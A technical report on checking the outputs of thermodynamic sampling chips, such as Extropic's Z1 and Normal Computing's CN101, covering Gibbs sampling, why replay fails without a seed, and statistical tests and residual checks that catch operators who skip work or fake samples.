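# Verifying computations on hardware where randomness is the computation itself

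## Chips that compute by drawing random samples

A sampling chip is a processor that outputs random draws from a probability distribution programmed by its user. The randomness comes from physical noise in the circuit, usually the thermal agitation of electrons in transistors. As Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* explains, designers of ordinary computers work hard to keep this kind of noise from flipping a 1 into a 0. A digital computer that needs random numbers therefore has to imitate them. It calculates a stream of random-looking digits from a starting number, called the seed, and anyone who has the seed can reproduce the stream. A chip that uses physical noise has no seed, so its output can't be reproduced this way.

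Many programs use large numbers of random samples, including image generators, simulations of molecules or markets, and statistical inference. The commercial argument for sampling chips is that digital hardware spends energy suppressing physical noise, then spends more energy producing artificial noise in software. Coles (2026) makes this argument for his company, Normal Computing, in *AI Inference Needs New Hardware*. The field is usually called thermodynamic computing, though that term also covers approaches with no random output. Two firms have implemented sampling in silicon. Extropic builds chips from two-valued random circuits, while Normal Computing started with continuous voltages.

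### From energies to probabilities

The basic part of an Extropic chip is the p-bit (probabilistic bit), a circuit that switches randomly between two values with a probability the user can set. Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) describes it as a voltage that jumps between a high and a low level. A second voltage controls the fraction of time the output is high. At the extremes of this control voltage, the output stays at 1 or 0, and in between, the probability follows a roughly S-shaped curve. Two readings in quick succession will usually match, because the circuit needs some time (its relaxation time) before its state no longer depends on the earlier one. Readings spaced much further apart than the relaxation time behave like independent flips of a biased coin.

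A single biased coin computes very little. The interesting distributions arise when p-bits influence one another, and the standard description of that influence is the Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets. It has variables s₁, s₂ and so on, each equal to +1 or −1, a bias h for each variable and a coupling J for each connected pair. Together these give every configuration, meaning every assignment of values to all the variables, an energy:

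E(s) = − Σ hᵢ sᵢ − Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

A positive bias lowers the energy when its variable is +1, and a positive coupling lowers the energy when its two variables agree. The Boltzmann distribution gives a configuration with energy E the probability exp(−E) / Z, so configurations with lower energy are more likely. Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E) over all configurations.

Two p-bits are enough to see this at work. Let the coupling be 1, the first bias 0.5 and the second bias 0.

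| s₁ | s₂ | Energy | exp(−energy) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1.5 | 4.482 | 0.644 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.087 |
| −1 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.032 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.649 | 0.237 |

The fourth column adds up to 6.960, which is Z. Four terms are easy to add, but n variables have 2ⁿ configurations, and for the 269,568 p-bits on Extropic's Z1 chip, that number has more than 81,000 digits. Anyone can still compute the energy of a configuration, and use two energies to find the ratio of the configurations' probabilities (the first row is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the second). But the probability itself depends on Z, so it is generally infeasible to compute for a large model. This limits much of what a checker can do.

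The chip never has to compute Z either, because it works by Gibbs updates. A Gibbs update redraws one variable at random, using the probabilities set by its neighbours' current values. Suppose the second p-bit in the example is +1. Then only the first and third rows remain possible, and the first p-bit should become +1 with probability 0.644 / (0.644 + 0.032), or 0.953. Z cancels out of this fraction. In general, the probability of +1 is sigmoid(2h + 2 Σ J s), where the sum runs over the neighbours and sigmoid(x) means 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). In the example, this gives sigmoid(1 + 2) = 0.953 when the second p-bit is +1 and sigmoid(1 − 2) = 0.269 when it is −1.

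A sweep is one round in which every variable is redrawn once. After enough sweeps, the chip visits the four configurations in the proportions shown in the table, wherever it started. The number of sweeps needed depends on how we measure closeness to those proportions, and two measures are common in this subject.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A faulty chip that ignores the first bias would give the event "the first p-bit is +1" a probability of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.731. No other event has a larger difference, so the distance is 0.231. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is an average over draws from the first distribution. For each draw, it takes the logarithm of the probability under the first distribution divided by the probability under the second. With natural logarithms, the divergence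 is 0.111 from the correct distribution to the faulty one and 0.120 in the other direction, so the order matters.

The mixing time is the number of sweeps needed before the samples come close to the intended distribution. If both p-bits in the example start at −1 and each sweep redraws the first and then the second, the total variation distance from the table is 0.46 after one sweep and 0.24 after two, and it first falls below 0.01 after seven. When the coupling is raised from 1 to 3, the same accuracy takes about 340 sweeps, because once the two p-bits agree, each makes the other unlikely to flip. Larger models also mix slowly. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from Extropic, reports that mixing slows as training sharpens a model, so the most useful models tend to be the slowest to sample accurately.

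Clamping, the last of the basic operations, means holding some variables fixed while the chip samples the others. If the first p-bit is clamped at −1, the second will come out −1 with probability sigmoid(2), or 0.881. The clamped variables act as an input and the free ones as a random output, which is how a chip with no built-in distinction between inputs and outputs can run a program.

### Extropic's Z1

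Z1 performs these updates in parallel on a flat grid. Amico and colleagues write its four wiring rules as pairs of offsets: (1,0), (2,1), (2,3) and (4,1). Each rule links a p-bit to four others, one for each quarter-turn of the offset, so a p-bit away from the edge of the grid has 16 neighbours, the farthest about 4.1 grid steps away. The two offsets in each rule add up to an odd number, so if the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every neighbour of a black p-bit is white, and every neighbour of a white one is black. Since p-bits of the same colour don't influence each other directly, the chip can redraw all the black p-bits at once and then all the white ones. These two half-steps make one sweep. Each redrawn p-bit becomes +1 with the probability sigmoid(2h + 2 Σ J s) given above.

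Z1 stores two couplings for each connection, one for each direction of influence. When the two are equal, the chip samples from the Boltzmann distribution of an Ising model. When they differ, the chip still settles into some distribution, but Amico and colleagues note that this distribution generally has no formula. A user who loads unequal values, by design or by mistake, therefore can't check the samples against an energy.

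Usually only some of the p-bits hold the answer. The rest are hidden variables, which let the model express richer distributions. The host computer discards their values when it reads the result. Wiring limits can also increase the number of p-bits needed. In one layout by Amico and colleagues, a chain of 18 p-bits represents a single variable of the user's model. To run a longer program, their method replaces each random step with a small clamped Ising model trained to imitate it, and feeds each model's output into the next.

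The distribution the chip is told to sample never exactly matches the one the user wanted. Amico and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the two over a whole program run is the sum of the average divergences of the individual steps. The error in the final output is at most this sum and can be much smaller. In one of their demonstrations, a program repeatedly chose where to take the next measurement of an unknown field. The compiled version picked the same spot as an exact calculation only 35% of the time, yet its final error was 0.259, compared with 0.260 for the exact method and 0.305 for random placement. A checker who compared the chip's samples with the distribution the user wanted, instead of the one defined by the couplings loaded on the chip, would count such disagreements as hardware faults.

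Reading data off the chip takes far more energy than producing it. By the paper's estimates, updating one p-bit takes about 7 femtojoules and reading out its state takes about 1.7 picojoules, some 240 times as much. The data link also limits how quickly states can be read. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), a study of language models for the chip, assumes a link of 25.6 gigabits per second. At that rate, a single snapshot of all the p-bits takes about 10 microseconds, in which the chip can do roughly 500 sweeps at top speed. An outside observer will therefore see only occasional snapshots of a long run unless the chip slows down.

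Extropic's documents give conflicting values for two of Z1's specifications. The launch announcement, *From One to One Billion* (2026), gives the chip 215,904 coupling parameters, which would be fewer than two connections per p-bit. The text of *Z1T* gives 2,135,904, which fits 16 neighbours per p-bit with some missing at the edges, and the smaller number looks like the larger one with a digit dropped. The sweep rate is harder to settle. The announcement gives a sampling rate above 50 MHz. Amico and colleagues expect one to ten million sweeps per second in their main text, while an appendix describes an improved p-bit and gives 50 MHz as the maximum. A verifier checking whether a job had time to mix should start from the lower range, since 50 MHz is five to fifty times higher.

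### Normal Computing's noisy voltages

The second family of machines replaces two-valued variables with continuous ones. Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues (2023), in *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications*, built a prototype on a circuit board from eight cells. Each cell is a small resonant circuit of a coil and capacitors, fed by a noisy current. Another 28 switchable connections, made with capacitors, link every cell to every other. The noise keeps the voltages moving, the connecting capacitors make them move together or apart, and after a while the joint distribution of the eight voltages settles into a Gaussian, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve.

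A user programs the chip by setting its capacitances, which can be written as a matrix with each cell's total capacitance on the diagonal and the negative of the connecting capacitance elsewhere. The covariances of the voltages (how strongly each pair varies together) are proportional to the inverse of that matrix. For example, if two cells have a capacitor of one unit each and another of one unit between them, the matrix has 2 on the diagonal and −1 off it. Its inverse has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 off it, so the two voltages have a correlation of one half. A user can therefore invert a matrix by setting the capacitors to represent it and averaging over many readings to estimate the covariances. Gaussians are also easier to check than Ising models, because the counterpart of the partition function comes from a determinant, which a digital computer can calculate quickly.

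As on a grid of p-bits, users have to wait because the first readings still reflect the starting state and readings taken too close together are correlated. Melanson and colleagues suggest leaving at least five correlation times between samples to bring the leftover correlation below one percent. The resistance and the largest eigenvalue of the capacitance matrix determine the correlation time. In the prototype, a reprogrammable digital chip generated pseudo-random currents as artificial noise and injected them into the cells. This tested how such a circuit turns noise into samples, but left the choice of noise source open.

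Coles calls Normal Computing's first chip, CN101, a stochastic digital computer. It consists of standard digital circuitry whose tiles run on independent local clocks. To simulate continuous random motion, it uses a scheme that the company developed for the purpose. *Lattice Random Walk Discretisations of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) describes this scheme, which builds the motion out of random steps with only two or three possible values. Coles also places the company's approach among those that do not wait for equilibrium. The device finishes on a set schedule, and its path is the calculation, so a checker cannot assume that a Boltzmann distribution describes the result. Coles does not specify whether CN101's random steps come from physical noise or from a digital generator, which any checker would have to find out first.

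### What exists at the end of 2026

Extropic's X0 is a test chip with a few separate random circuits: p-bits, a version of the p-bit with more than two possible values, and sources of Gaussian noise. It is part of XTR-0, a desktop platform that connects it to an ordinary processor. Extropic says it has built dozens of XTR-0 systems and shipped them to early adopters, and that it runs a cluster of them for remote users. The company described X0 as too small to be commercially useful.

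Z1 is at an earlier stage. Extropic announced in summer 2026 that it had taped out the chip, meaning it had finished the design and sent it for manufacture. Early access should follow in 2027, according to both the announcement and Extropic's product list, *Thermodynamic Hardware*. The plans include a stick with two chips, a card with sixteen and a cluster of a billion p-bits.

Nearly everything published about Z1's performance is therefore a forecast. Amico and colleagues ran all their demonstrations in software and based their energy figures on circuit simulation. For one image-generation workload, the refined energy estimate was 9.8 times the company's earlier projection. *Z1T*, which uses p-bits averaged over repeated draws as the units of a neural network, projects about 139 times less energy per token than an Nvidia H100 graphics chip. That ratio assumes the H100 runs at 10% of its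 peak, and it falls to 14 at full utilisation. Both ratios exclude the final step that turns the network's output into word probabilities.

CN101, by contrast, has produced data. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), by ARIA, the British government agency that funds part of the work, dates the first successful test to August 2025. In the small-scale results that Normal Computing prepared for the 2026 Hot Chips conference, one chip produced handwritten digits, and six chips working together produced tiny colour images with a pixel error near 0.06 against a conventional calculation. ARIA says it remains unclear how far the approach can scale. Normal Computing's roadmap, *NORMAL ASICs*, lists a successor, CN201, for 2026, and the company has since shifted its main focus to running large language models.

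Funding for these chips has arrived before the machines themselves. *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst* (Goldman, 2026) reported the firm's latest funding round in March. In July, Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million to bring up the first Z1 clusters and make a successor, Z1.5, at an American foundry. The uses listed in the letter include robots, autonomous systems and defence.

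### Who would check such a chip

In this report, the operator is the party that runs the chip and makes claims about what it computed. The verifier checks those claims and does not trust the operator.

The most likely verifier in the near term is a paying customer. Extropic already offers remote access to its XTR-0 cluster and plans to offer the same for Z1. A remote customer sends biases and couplings and receives strings of +1 and −1. An operator trying to cut costs could run a tenth of the promised sweeps, or send the same samples to two customers, and the strings would look just as random. The customer also depends on calibration. Extropic measures at the factory how each X0 circuit's control voltages translate into probabilities, and XTR-0 applies that translation without showing it to the user. If the calibration drifts, an honest operator will deliver wrong samples without knowing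 it.

The uses that Extropic advertises include markets and biology, and a financial regulator might want evidence that a bank's risk figure came from the model the bank had declared. AI rules that depend on the amount of computation behind a model typically count arithmetic operations, and a Gibbs update driven by thermal noise is not obviously an arithmetic operation. Someone would have to decide what to count before anyone could verify the total.

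Verification is hardest when rival companies or states have agreed not to train AI models above some size. Suppose one of them runs a large cluster of sampling chips and says it is simulating proteins. The other parties need grounds for believing this, but the operator may have legitimate commercial or military reasons to keep the couplings secret. The problem is hypothetical today because no sampling chip in users' hands could train a model that such an agreement would cover. A billion-p-bit cluster might change that, and its builders are still deciding what it will record about the computations it runs.

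## Why running the computation again does not settle the question

The most direct way to check a computation is to run it again and compare the outputs. If the job is deterministic, a single differing bit shows that something went wrong or that the operator's claim is false. Plans for verifying AI agreements use this method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes one arrangement in which physically secured chips re-run parts of a declared workload. Sensors such as power meters help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the data centre did.

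Researchers have recently made re-execution exact for language models on GPUs by tracing every difference between two runs to a cause that the operator can specify. On a sampling chip, the differences come from thermal noise, which the operator cannot specify in advance.

### Exact re-execution on GPUs

Two runs of the same job on GPUs often give slightly different results, usually because of rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers, which are too coarse near 65,504 to register a change of 1. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, and then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,504, and adding 65,504 to that gives 0. A GPU splits long sums into pieces and adds them in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests processed together (the batch size). In a language model, a tiny difference can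 change one word, and the rest of the text then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even with random word choice switched off.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that this variation is almost entirely predictable. Repeated runs of unmodified software gave bit-identical results as long as the hardware type, software versions, number format, batch size and the way the model was split across chips stayed the same. Different cards of the same type also gave identical results. The number of other requests in a batch could change the results, but their content did not. The only source of randomness was a form of addition in which partial sums are added in whatever order they arrive, and it appeared only in certain software for models compressed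 to integers.

Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In a test on one block of a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from the GPU, bit for bit. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia chips in the same way. A verifier therefore doesn't need the operator's hardware to rerun the computation.

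Emulation is slow, but a verifier can check a random sample of the operator's records instead of all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 1% false records, 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection, however many records there are. Rounding errors can also help reveal unreported jobs, because adding a job to a batch changes the batch size, which often changes the last digits of the other results.

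These experiments covered inference, the use of a trained model, and only on Nvidia chips. Training software uses order-dependent addition in more places. According to Cankaya, deterministic substitutes exist, and developers of the largest models already prefer them.

### What a seed is worth

Language models also use randomness on purpose. At each step the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score, and the software picks a token at random, favoring higher scores. A common method adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If two tokens score 2.0 and 1.5 and their random numbers are 0.3 and 1.1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the software picks the second token. A verifier who has the seed can regenerate 0.3 and 1.1, and will get the same token unless rounding changes which of two nearly equal totals is higher.

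Karvonen and colleagues built a test on this for cases where the verifier can't match the operator's hardware and software exactly. The verifier passes the finished text through a trusted copy of the model, regenerates the random numbers and measures how far each token fell short of the one that should have won. With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, so their shortfall was zero. The few mismatches are enough to reveal an operator who takes shortcuts to save money. The test detected 4-bit quantization, which stores each of the model's weights in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler shortcut, compressing only the model's stored record of the text so far. Without a seed, the verifier has to rely on the tokens' average probability, which takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples to reveal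 some faults. An operator can also defeat this check by adjusting the output's average.

### Thermal noise has no seed

A chip driven by thermal noise has no seed to share. In Extropic's description of X0, no input to a circuit selects the outcome of a random draw. The nearest equivalent would be the exact state of the electrons in every circuit, which nobody can record or restore. Restarting the chip from the same configuration doesn't reproduce the run, because new noise enters at every update.

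In the two-p-bit model from the previous section, two honest runs give the same configuration with probability 0.644² + 0.087² + 0.032² + 0.237², or about 0.48, so a strict comparison would fail an honest operator more than half the time. An operator who skipped the sampling and always returned the most likely configuration would pass more often, matching the verifier's run 64% of the time. In larger models, matches between honest runs can become extremely rare. Two runs of 100 independent, unbiased p-bits agree about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

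Accepting outputs that are close enough doesn't repair the test. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tried this with a language model answering questions. The verifier re-ran the step several times and accepted the operator's answer if it was typically close enough in meaning to the new ones. The chosen threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats and rejected 104 of 105 answers to a different question. But with five re-runs per check, fabricated answers to the right question still passed in 27 of 29 trials. More re-runs made no difference, because they make the distance measurement more precise but don't change the threshold. For p-bits, almost all outputs are equally close. Two honest strings from 1,000 unbiased, independent p-bits differ in about 500 places, and a string that an operator makes up with a software generator differs from an honest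 one in about as many.

### Digital machines built from p-bits

Some p-bit computers do have seeds, because their randomness is digital. The largest is among them. Aadit, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, linked 18 reprogrammable chips, known as FPGAs, into a machine that performs a trillion updates per second. Each p-bit follows the rule

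s = sign(tanh(I) + r)

where I is its bias plus the sum of its neighbours' values times their couplings, and r is a random number between −1 and +1. As Singh, Mohseni-Rajaee and colleagues (2026), in *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion*, point out, this is an exact Gibbs update. In the two-p-bit model, when the second p-bit is +1, I is 1.5 and tanh(I) is 0.905. The first p-bit then becomes +1 unless r falls below −0.905, which happens 4.7% of the time, as it should.

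On the million-p-bit machine, r comes from pseudo-random generators on the chips. Anyone who knows their starting states, the initial configuration, the couplings, the number format and the order of updates can in principle recompute every flip. The order is predictable because all 18 chips run from a single clock and update the same group of p-bits at the same moment. An earlier machine from the project has six chips with independent clocks, so the time when a neighbour's new value arrives from another chip depends on how the clocks drift, and the generators' starting states alone wouldn't determine the result. The big machine might have a similar problem when it runs at three times its design speed, because some signals then arrive too late.

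Aadit and colleagues compared their machine with a GPU by how quickly the energy falls as the number of sweeps grows. The fitted exponents were 0.2820 and 0.2836. This comparison needs no shared seed. In a separate sampling experiment, they replaced the usual random number generator because correlations in its output can bias the distribution. A replay with the usual generator would have matched the original run bit for bit, including any such bias. So replay can show that the operator ran the declared program, but not that the program samples correctly.

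Software simulations of sampling chips can be replayed too. Extropic is opening remote access to GPU simulations of Z1 and plans to add real Z1 clusters to the same service later. A customer could ask for the seed of a simulated run and use it to replay the run and check the result. Once jobs run on the physical chips, customers will no longer be able to do this, even if they submit jobs the same way.

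### Recording the noise, or replacing it

An operator might try to make a physical chip replayable by recording its random outcomes. This is practical when the chip does little more than generate them. In *A Framework for Stochastic Differentiable Programming*, Verdon, Tyrpak and colleagues (2026) used X0 to supply biased coin flips to two standard estimation methods that otherwise run as ordinary digital programs. The host computer receives every flip, so it could keep a log that a verifier could use to repeat the arithmetic.

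Z1 does its sampling inside the array, where the host can't observe it. Recording one bit per update would produce 270 gigabits per second at a million sweeps per second, more than ten times the assumed capacity of the data link, and 2.7 terabits per second at ten million. Logging every update would also take nearly all the chip's energy, because reading a p-bit uses 240 times as much energy as updating it. Another figure from Amico and colleagues, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules for a sweep of the whole chip, works out to roughly 1.2 femtojoules per p-bit and would raise that ratio to about 1,400.

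Replacing the noise with pseudo-random numbers would require a different chip. In a thermal p-bit, the noise and the decision happen in the same circuit, so there is nowhere to insert a number from outside. The designer would have to return to a digital p-bit, which compares a supplied number with a threshold. Singh and colleagues estimate how many 32-bit random numbers different devices can produce per joule: 3.5 billion for a GPU, 600 billion for an FPGA and a projected 15,625 billion for circuits based on small magnetic devices. The FPGA uses 1.7 picojoules per number, about 240 times the 7 femtojoules estimated for a whole update on Z1. Custom circuits and shorter random numbers would narrow the gap, but the case for sampling chips depends on avoiding the energy needed to generate random numbers this way.

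Even a complete log can't show that the random events it records took place, and more bandwidth wouldn't fix this. Alimoğlu's protocol records each live random value and reinserts it when the verifier re-runs the step, which shows only that the output follows from the record. One step in the test system fetched a random integer from an online service, and since the integer was nearly the whole output, little remained to check. Thermal p-bits are the extreme case, because the recorded outcome is the output.

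### What to specify instead of an output

If no single output is correct, a contract or rule has to specify something else, most simply a number with an error bar. In the two-p-bit model, the first p-bit should be +1 with probability 0.731. If an honest operator and a verifier using a GPU each draw 10,000 independent samples from this model, each estimate has a standard error of 0.0044. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.0063, so chance would rarely explain a gap above 0.02. If the samples are correlated, the error bar has to be based on the effective number of independent samples, which is smaller. Verdon and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they ran the same program with X0 and then with a software generator, and found that the estimates were consistent.

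A distribution can be wrong even when its averages are correct. Suppose the coupling between the two p-bits fails, but each still comes out +1 with the right overall probability. Both averages would be correct, but the total variation distance from the intended distribution would be 0.30. Checking more averages, such as how often the two agree, would catch this fault, but the number of possible averages grows exponentially with the number of p-bits. Aadit and colleagues note that exact comparisons with the Boltzmann distribution are limited to toy problems. As a proxy, they used the average magnetisation, which measures how strongly the p-bits lean towards one value overall.

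A stricter contract could promise samples from a distribution within a stated total variation distance of the Boltzmann distribution, which is the equilibrium for the given biases and couplings. This covers every average at once, because no event's probability can be off by more than the stated distance. The promise only makes sense if the couplings are equal in both directions. It also makes the operator responsible for mixing. With a coupling of 3, the two-p-bit model is still about 0.2 from equilibrium after 100 sweeps, so an operator who ran exactly the 100 sweeps a customer ordered would break a promise to be within 0.01, even with flawless hardware. Checking such a promise from samples alone is called identity testing, and it is hard for large models.

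The contract can also specify the process by stating the starting configuration, the order of the updates, the number of sweeps and the probability for each update. Suppose both p-bits start at −1. The first becomes +1 with probability 0.269, and if it does, the second becomes +1 with probability 0.881. Both are therefore +1 after one sweep with probability 0.237. At equilibrium that probability would be 0.644, but 0.237 is correct for an operator who promised a single sweep. Specifying the process works for chains that haven't mixed, for unequal couplings and for machines that stop on a schedule without waiting for equilibrium.

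Specifying the updates also fixes how much computing the operator must do. An operator could produce a correct average or set of samples on a GPU, or with a cleverer algorithm and a fraction of the updates. That may not matter to a customer who wants a risk figure, but it would matter a great deal to parties to an agreement that limits computation, so they have more use for a specification of the updates. Its weakness is that a direct check needs the intermediate states, which Z1 produces faster than it can send them out.

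As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a verification protocol for sampling chips. The closest work concerns quantum computers, which also return random samples. In *Verifiable Sampling for Delegated Generative Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a client sends a server many rounds of work and secretly chooses at random which rounds are tests. Blind quantum computation hides what the machine is computing from the server's operator, so the operator can't behave well only on the tests. The protocol delivers an output distribution within a set error of the correct one, and its chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

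A customer of a sampling chip could mix tests in with real jobs, for instance by including models small enough to solve exactly. Hiding the tests would be harder, because the chip needs its biases and couplings in plain form. An operator who can read them may recognise the test models and run only those properly.

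## Results that can be checked one at a time

Many users of a sampling chip want a number, a vector or a good configuration rather than a random sample, and the randomness is only a means of computing it. Two correct runs will still differ, but their answers should be close to each other, and a verifier can often test an answer without knowing what random noise occurred during the run. Averages, linear algebra and optimisation differ considerably in how much such a test proves and whether it takes less work than the original computation.

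### Averages, and a language model built from them

Extropic's Z1T language models rely on averaging throughout. A neural network layer typically multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products and applies a function such as tanh, which levels off at −1 and +1. A p-bit does the same on average. It becomes +1 with probability sigmoid(2x) and −1 otherwise, where x is its bias plus the weighted sum of its neighbours' values, so its mean is 2 sigmoid(2x) − 1, which equals tanh(x). Extropic therefore plans to sample each output p-bit N times and use the average as the layer's output. Each output p-bit's 16 connections link it to four input values, each encoded in four p-bits with weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32.

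The error of such an average is easy to derive. A draw is always +1 or −1, so its square is always 1 and its variance is 1 − m², where m is the true mean. Averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N, which gives a standard error of

√((1 − m²) / N)

With the 32 draws in Extropic's estimates, the error is about 0.18 when m is near 0. Extropic converts the error to bits of precision by requiring it to be no larger than one step of a k-bit number, σ/√N ≤ 2⁻ᵏ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single draw. The precision is therefore at most ½ log₂ N − log₂ σ bits, which is 2.5 bits for N = 32 and σ = 1. Each further bit takes four times as many draws, so eight bits would take 65,536.

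An error bar of 0.18 makes a single output nearly useless as evidence, but the model in Extropic's energy estimate has 512 outputs per layer. A verifier can recompute each tanh digitally, subtract it from the chip's average and divide by the standard error to get a z-score, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if the chip is working properly. Adding the 512 z-scores and dividing by √512 gives a pooled score that also has standard deviation 1. For outputs near 0, this amounts to measuring their shared bias with a standard error of 1/√(512 × 32), or about 0.008. If a calibration fault pushes every output up by 0.02, the pooled score will average 2.6. A working chip would produce a score that far from 0 in about one layer in a hundred. Pooling the same layer over ten tokens raises the average to 8.1, a score that chance would almost never produce.

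Biases in opposite directions cancel in the pooled score. To catch them, the verifier can use a chi-squared test, which adds the squares of the z-scores. For a layer without faults, the sum should be about 512, give or take 32. The table shows the average result of both tests for several faults, assuming true means near 0.

| What happened in the layer | Pooled score | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
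| Honest run | 0 | 512 |
| Every output 0.02 too high | 2.6 | 518 |
| Half 0.02 too high, half 0.02 too low | 0 | 518 |
| Half 0.1 too high, half 0.1 too low | 0 | 671 |
| 8 draws per output instead of 32 | 0 | 2,048 |
| Exact tanh, rounded to look like an average of 32 draws | 0 | 5 |

Even the chi-squared test cannot detect opposite biases of 0.02 in one layer. If each output keeps its bias from token to token, the verifier can average that output's errors over many tokens before squaring them. This raises the sum of squares by 2.6 standard deviations after about 13 tokens, compared with about 156 if the verifier squares the errors before averaging.

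The test is very good at catching an operator who takes too few draws, but correlated draws also raise the sum. If the p-bits have no time to relax between readings and successive draws have a correlation of one half, 32 draws carry as much information as 11 independent ones, and an honest layer's sum rises to about 1,500. The verifier therefore needs to know the relaxation time before treating a high sum as cheating. A low sum, as in the last row, reveals an operator who computed the layer digitally. That operator can avoid detection by adding artificial noise of the right size, but a customer who only wants the answer loses nothing in that case.

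### Getting hold of the intermediate values

To run these tests, the verifier needs the layer's weights and biases, the inputs it received and the averages it returned. If the host computer clamps the inputs to fixed values, the verifier can compare the returned averages with the recomputed tanh. But if the inputs come from another sampled layer, they change from draw to draw, and because tanh is curved, the average of the tanh differs from the tanh of the average. Suppose the weighted sum is 1.5 in half of the draws and 0.5 in the other half. The output will average 0.684, while the tanh of the average sum is 0.762. A verifier who knew only the average input would report a bias of 0.078 on a perfect chip. To avoid this error, the verifier needs the inputs of every draw, and a verifier who has those might as well test single updates.

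Most of these values never leave the chip. Extropic's time estimate for one token includes 25 sequential sampling layers but only five data transfers from Z1 to the accompanying FPGA. The five transfers take 3.2 microseconds, exactly the time needed to send 32 draws of 512 outputs five times over the assumed link. Extropic's energy estimate implies about 672,000 draws per token. Amico and colleagues estimate that reading a p-bit takes 1.7 picojoules. At that rate, reading every draw would take about 1.1 microjoules, roughly four times Extropic's estimate for the entire token. A counter next to each p-bit would reduce 32 draws to a six-bit total, but in Extropic's plan the FPGA averages the draws, so every draw it uses has to cross the link.

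Random spot checks reduce the computation needed for re-execution on GPUs, but they are harder to arrange on this hardware. A GPU operator can store the inputs and regenerate any intermediate value on request, whereas random draws on this hardware are lost unless they are read before the chip overwrites its state. The verifier therefore has to tell the operator which tokens to record before that happens, and from then on the operator knows which tokens to compute properly.

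The check also takes more energy than the sampling it checks, because the verifier does the layer's work on a digital machine, which the chip was built to avoid. One layer has 512 outputs with four inputs each, so the verifier needs 2,048 multiplications and additions and 512 evaluations of tanh. By Extropic's figures for an FPGA, these take about 2.4 nanojoules if each tanh counts as one operation. Drawing the layer's 16,384 samples takes about 0.2 nanojoules. A verifier who checks one token in a hundred would use far less energy than the operator, subject to the problem of unread draws.

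Extropic estimates that sampling uses only 8.74 nanojoules per token, compared with 285.78 nanojoules for the digital steps on the FPGA, excluding the final readout that scores every possible next token. About 97% of that energy goes to steps that a verifier can replay exactly, given the recorded averages as inputs. With the readout included, the total rises to about 136.4 microjoules and the sampled share falls below 0.01%. These figures are projections, and the one for the FPGA includes assumed standby power as well as arithmetic. The energy share is also a poor measure of how much sampling affects the text, because the sampled layers feed everything that follows. If a recorded average is false, a verifier can replay the digital steps perfectly and still reproduce text that depends on it.

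A verifier without any intermediate values can still compare final results. Extropic has released the weights of a first model, Z1T-0, and mlx-community's *Z1T-0 (MLX)* adapts it to ordinary Apple computers. When both versions always choose the highest-scoring token, they produce identical text, and their scores differ by at most about 0.014 because of rounding. This gives the verifier an exact digital reference, but a run on Z1 would differ from it by much more than rounding. Extropic's published scaling results leave out the coarse encoding of activations, so a verifier can't learn from them how far 25 noisy layers may move the final scores. Someone would have to simulate many noisy runs to find out.

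### Linear equations on a Gaussian chip

For linear algebra, the verifier has a better option than repeating the work. *Thermodynamic Linear Algebra* (Aifer, Donatella and colleagues, 2023) shows how to solve the system Ax = b on noisy oscillators like those in Normal Computing's prototype. The matrix A sets the couplings between the oscillators, and each entry of b acts as a constant force on one of them. Noise makes the oscillators jitter around the point where the forces balance, which is the solution x = A⁻¹b. At equilibrium, their positions have a Gaussian distribution with mean A⁻¹b and covariance A⁻¹/β, where β is the inverse temperature, so a circuit that averages the positions over time returns the solution. A must be symmetric with positive eigenvalues. Other systems need a conversion that makes the answer harder to compute accurately.

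The natural check is to multiply the returned x by A and subtract b. The result, called the residual, is zero for an exact solution. Aifer and colleagues also use the residual to define success. Their protocol guarantees that the length of the residual, divided by the length of b, stays below a chosen error with a chosen probability. Halving the permitted error quadruples the averaging time, and halving the permitted chance of failure doubles it.

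The verifier can set a tolerance from the number of samples. If the chip averages N independent readings, the error in x has covariance A⁻¹/(βN). Multiplying that error by A gives the residual, which has covariance A/(βN) and a typical length of √(tr(A)/(βN)), where tr(A) is the sum of A's diagonal entries. The verifier can compute this length without knowing the solution. When an analogue circuit does the averaging and returns only the result, the effective N is roughly the averaging time divided by twice the correlation time.

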